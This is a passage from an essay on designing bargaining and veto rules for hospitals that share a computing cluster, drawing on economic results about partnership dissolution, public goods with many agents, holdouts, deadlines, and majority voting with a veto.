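To reach this result, both hospitals could submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if B's bid is at least as high as A's ask. Each hospital then shifts its price in its own favor. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value v asks 2v/3 + 1/4. If the block is worth 0.5 to A and 0.7 to B, A asks 0.58 and B bids 0.55, so they miss a trade that would have given them a combined gain of 0.2.

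Making equal ownership the default can solve the problem. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that partners who start with equal shares can always transfer a jointly owned asset to whoever values it most, and that partners with roughly equal shares often can too. With two partners and values between 0 and 1 as before, any division from about 21–79 to 50–50 works. Both hospitals could bid for the whole block, and the higher bidder could pay the other for its half at a price midway between the bids.

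Equal shares help because neither hospital knows in advance whether it will buy or sell. A seller is tempted to overstate what the resource is worth to it and a buyer to understate it, so for a hospital that could be either, these temptations largely cancel out. This is another reason to give parties guaranteed shares of a cluster. The reasoning depends on the hospitals' values being independent and from the same range, and on both being able to pay. Protections that ought to belong entirely to one side, such as hospital A's control over its patient records, should not be split to make negotiations easier.

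### Why large groups have more trouble

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990), George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when everyone must consent to paying for a shared good, the chance of providing it can fall toward zero as the group grows, even if the good is almost certainly worth its cost. The result applies when the cost per person is higher than the lowest value anyone might place on the good.

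Suppose some hospitals are considering a backup power supply for their cluster. It is worth either 1 or 3 to each hospital, with equal probability, and costs 1.5 per hospital. The average value is 2, so a large group should nearly always build it. The table compares how often building is worthwhile with how often the best voluntary procedure results in building.

| Hospitals | Building is worthwhile | Best voluntary procedure builds |
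|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 88% | 71% |
| 10 | 95% | 49% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.6% |

A hospital that values the supply at 3 can claim to value it at only 1 and ask to pay less. With two hospitals this is risky, because the claim may stop the project. With a hundred, one hospital's claim hardly ever affects whether the project goes ahead, so each hospital will pay little more than 1 to keep the project likely, which is not enough to fund it. To raise more, the group has to threaten to cancel in so many cases that it almost never builds.

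If the group could require every hospital to pay 1.5, it could build almost every time. But about half the hospitals would then pay 1.5 for something worth 1 to them. In a large group, the designer may have to choose between letting everyone refuse to pay and providing the shared good.

### Paying people who would otherwise refuse

A project worth having should produce enough money to compensate the people it harms, but people who can name their own price have a reason to exaggerate their losses. After Argentina defaulted on its debt in 2001, holders of about 93% of the bonds eventually accepted new ones worth much less. A few funds refused and sued, and in 2016 Argentina agreed to pay the four largest of them $4.65 billion, or 75% of what they claimed. Many newer government bonds let a large majority of holders, often 75%, accept terms on behalf of everyone.

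British company law has a similar rule for takeovers. A bidder that has acquired 90% of the shares it offered to buy can make the remaining holders sell on the same terms, so they get no extra money by holding out. But such rules replace the right to refuse with a right to payment, which is reasonable for shares but much less so for medical records.

Offering money can also make people less willing to agree. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and reported the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). Without compensation, 50.8% said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly payments, support fell to 24.6%, and larger offers changed almost nobody's mind. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think the payment displaced a sense of civic duty. Residents may feel no such duty to accept a private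 company's data center, so the effect could be smaller.

### Time limits and stated reasons

A veto that expires limits how much its holder can demand for giving it up. The British House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but can't stop them for good. If a project would bring in 10 a year for ten years, a permanent veto puts 100 at stake, while a one-year delay puts only about 10 at stake. The delay still gives people time to find mistakes and organize against a bad plan.

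In laboratory bargaining experiments published in 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker found that people reached a large share of their agreements in the last few seconds before the deadline. Waiting that long is risky, and it favors whoever minds the default least. If the cluster stands idle after the deadline, a hospital that wants it idle only has to keep talking. The designer therefore needs to choose the default before setting a deadline.

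The designer could also allow vetoes only for particular reasons. When the European Union makes some foreign-policy decisions by majority, a member state can prevent a vote by citing "vital and stated reasons of national policy." The hospitals could allow a veto over a risk to patients but not over a price dispute. This probably deters the most blatant hold-outs, since they have to defend a false reason to colleagues they will meet again.

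Hold-outs are harder to limit when they can give a plausible reason for objecting. In December 2023, while Hungary was threatening to block EU aid to Ukraine, the European Commission released about €10 billion of funds it had withheld from Hungary. Critics called this blackmail, but the Commission said Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms. Somebody has to judge such claims, and if the judge can overrule a sincere objection, the veto is closer to a right to be heard.

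### Majority rule with a veto

People also block proposals without trying to extract concessions. Under unanimity, a "no" can mean "this would harm me" or only "my evidence suggests that this is a bad idea." Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) argue for replacing unanimity with a majority vote in which any member can also cast a veto. Members could then veto a proposal that would harm them, and vote no if they only have evidence that it is a bad idea.

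Suppose three hospitals all want a new model if it is safe and not otherwise. The model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each hospital runs its own test, which is correct 70% of the time.

| Rule | Chance of the right decision |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, with each hospital voting as its test suggests | 66% |
| Unanimity, with each hospital allowing for how the others vote | 68% |
| Majority with a veto | 78% |

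If the hospitals vote honestly under unanimity, they reject a safe model about two times in three, because one mistaken test is enough to block it. Strategic hospitals sometimes vote yes despite a bad result, but this helps only a little. Under majority rule with a veto, no hospital in this example has a reason to use the veto, so they can pool their evidence. A hospital that would be harmed even by a safe model can still veto it. The same three economists tested this rule in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017) and found that it did better than unanimity.

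This seems to be an easy improvement for a group that insists on individual vetoes, since it takes no power away from anyone. But because everyone keeps their veto, it doesn't stop a hospital from vetoing a safe model to get paid for changing its mind. How much the hospital can demand still depends on what everyone gets if the model is never used.
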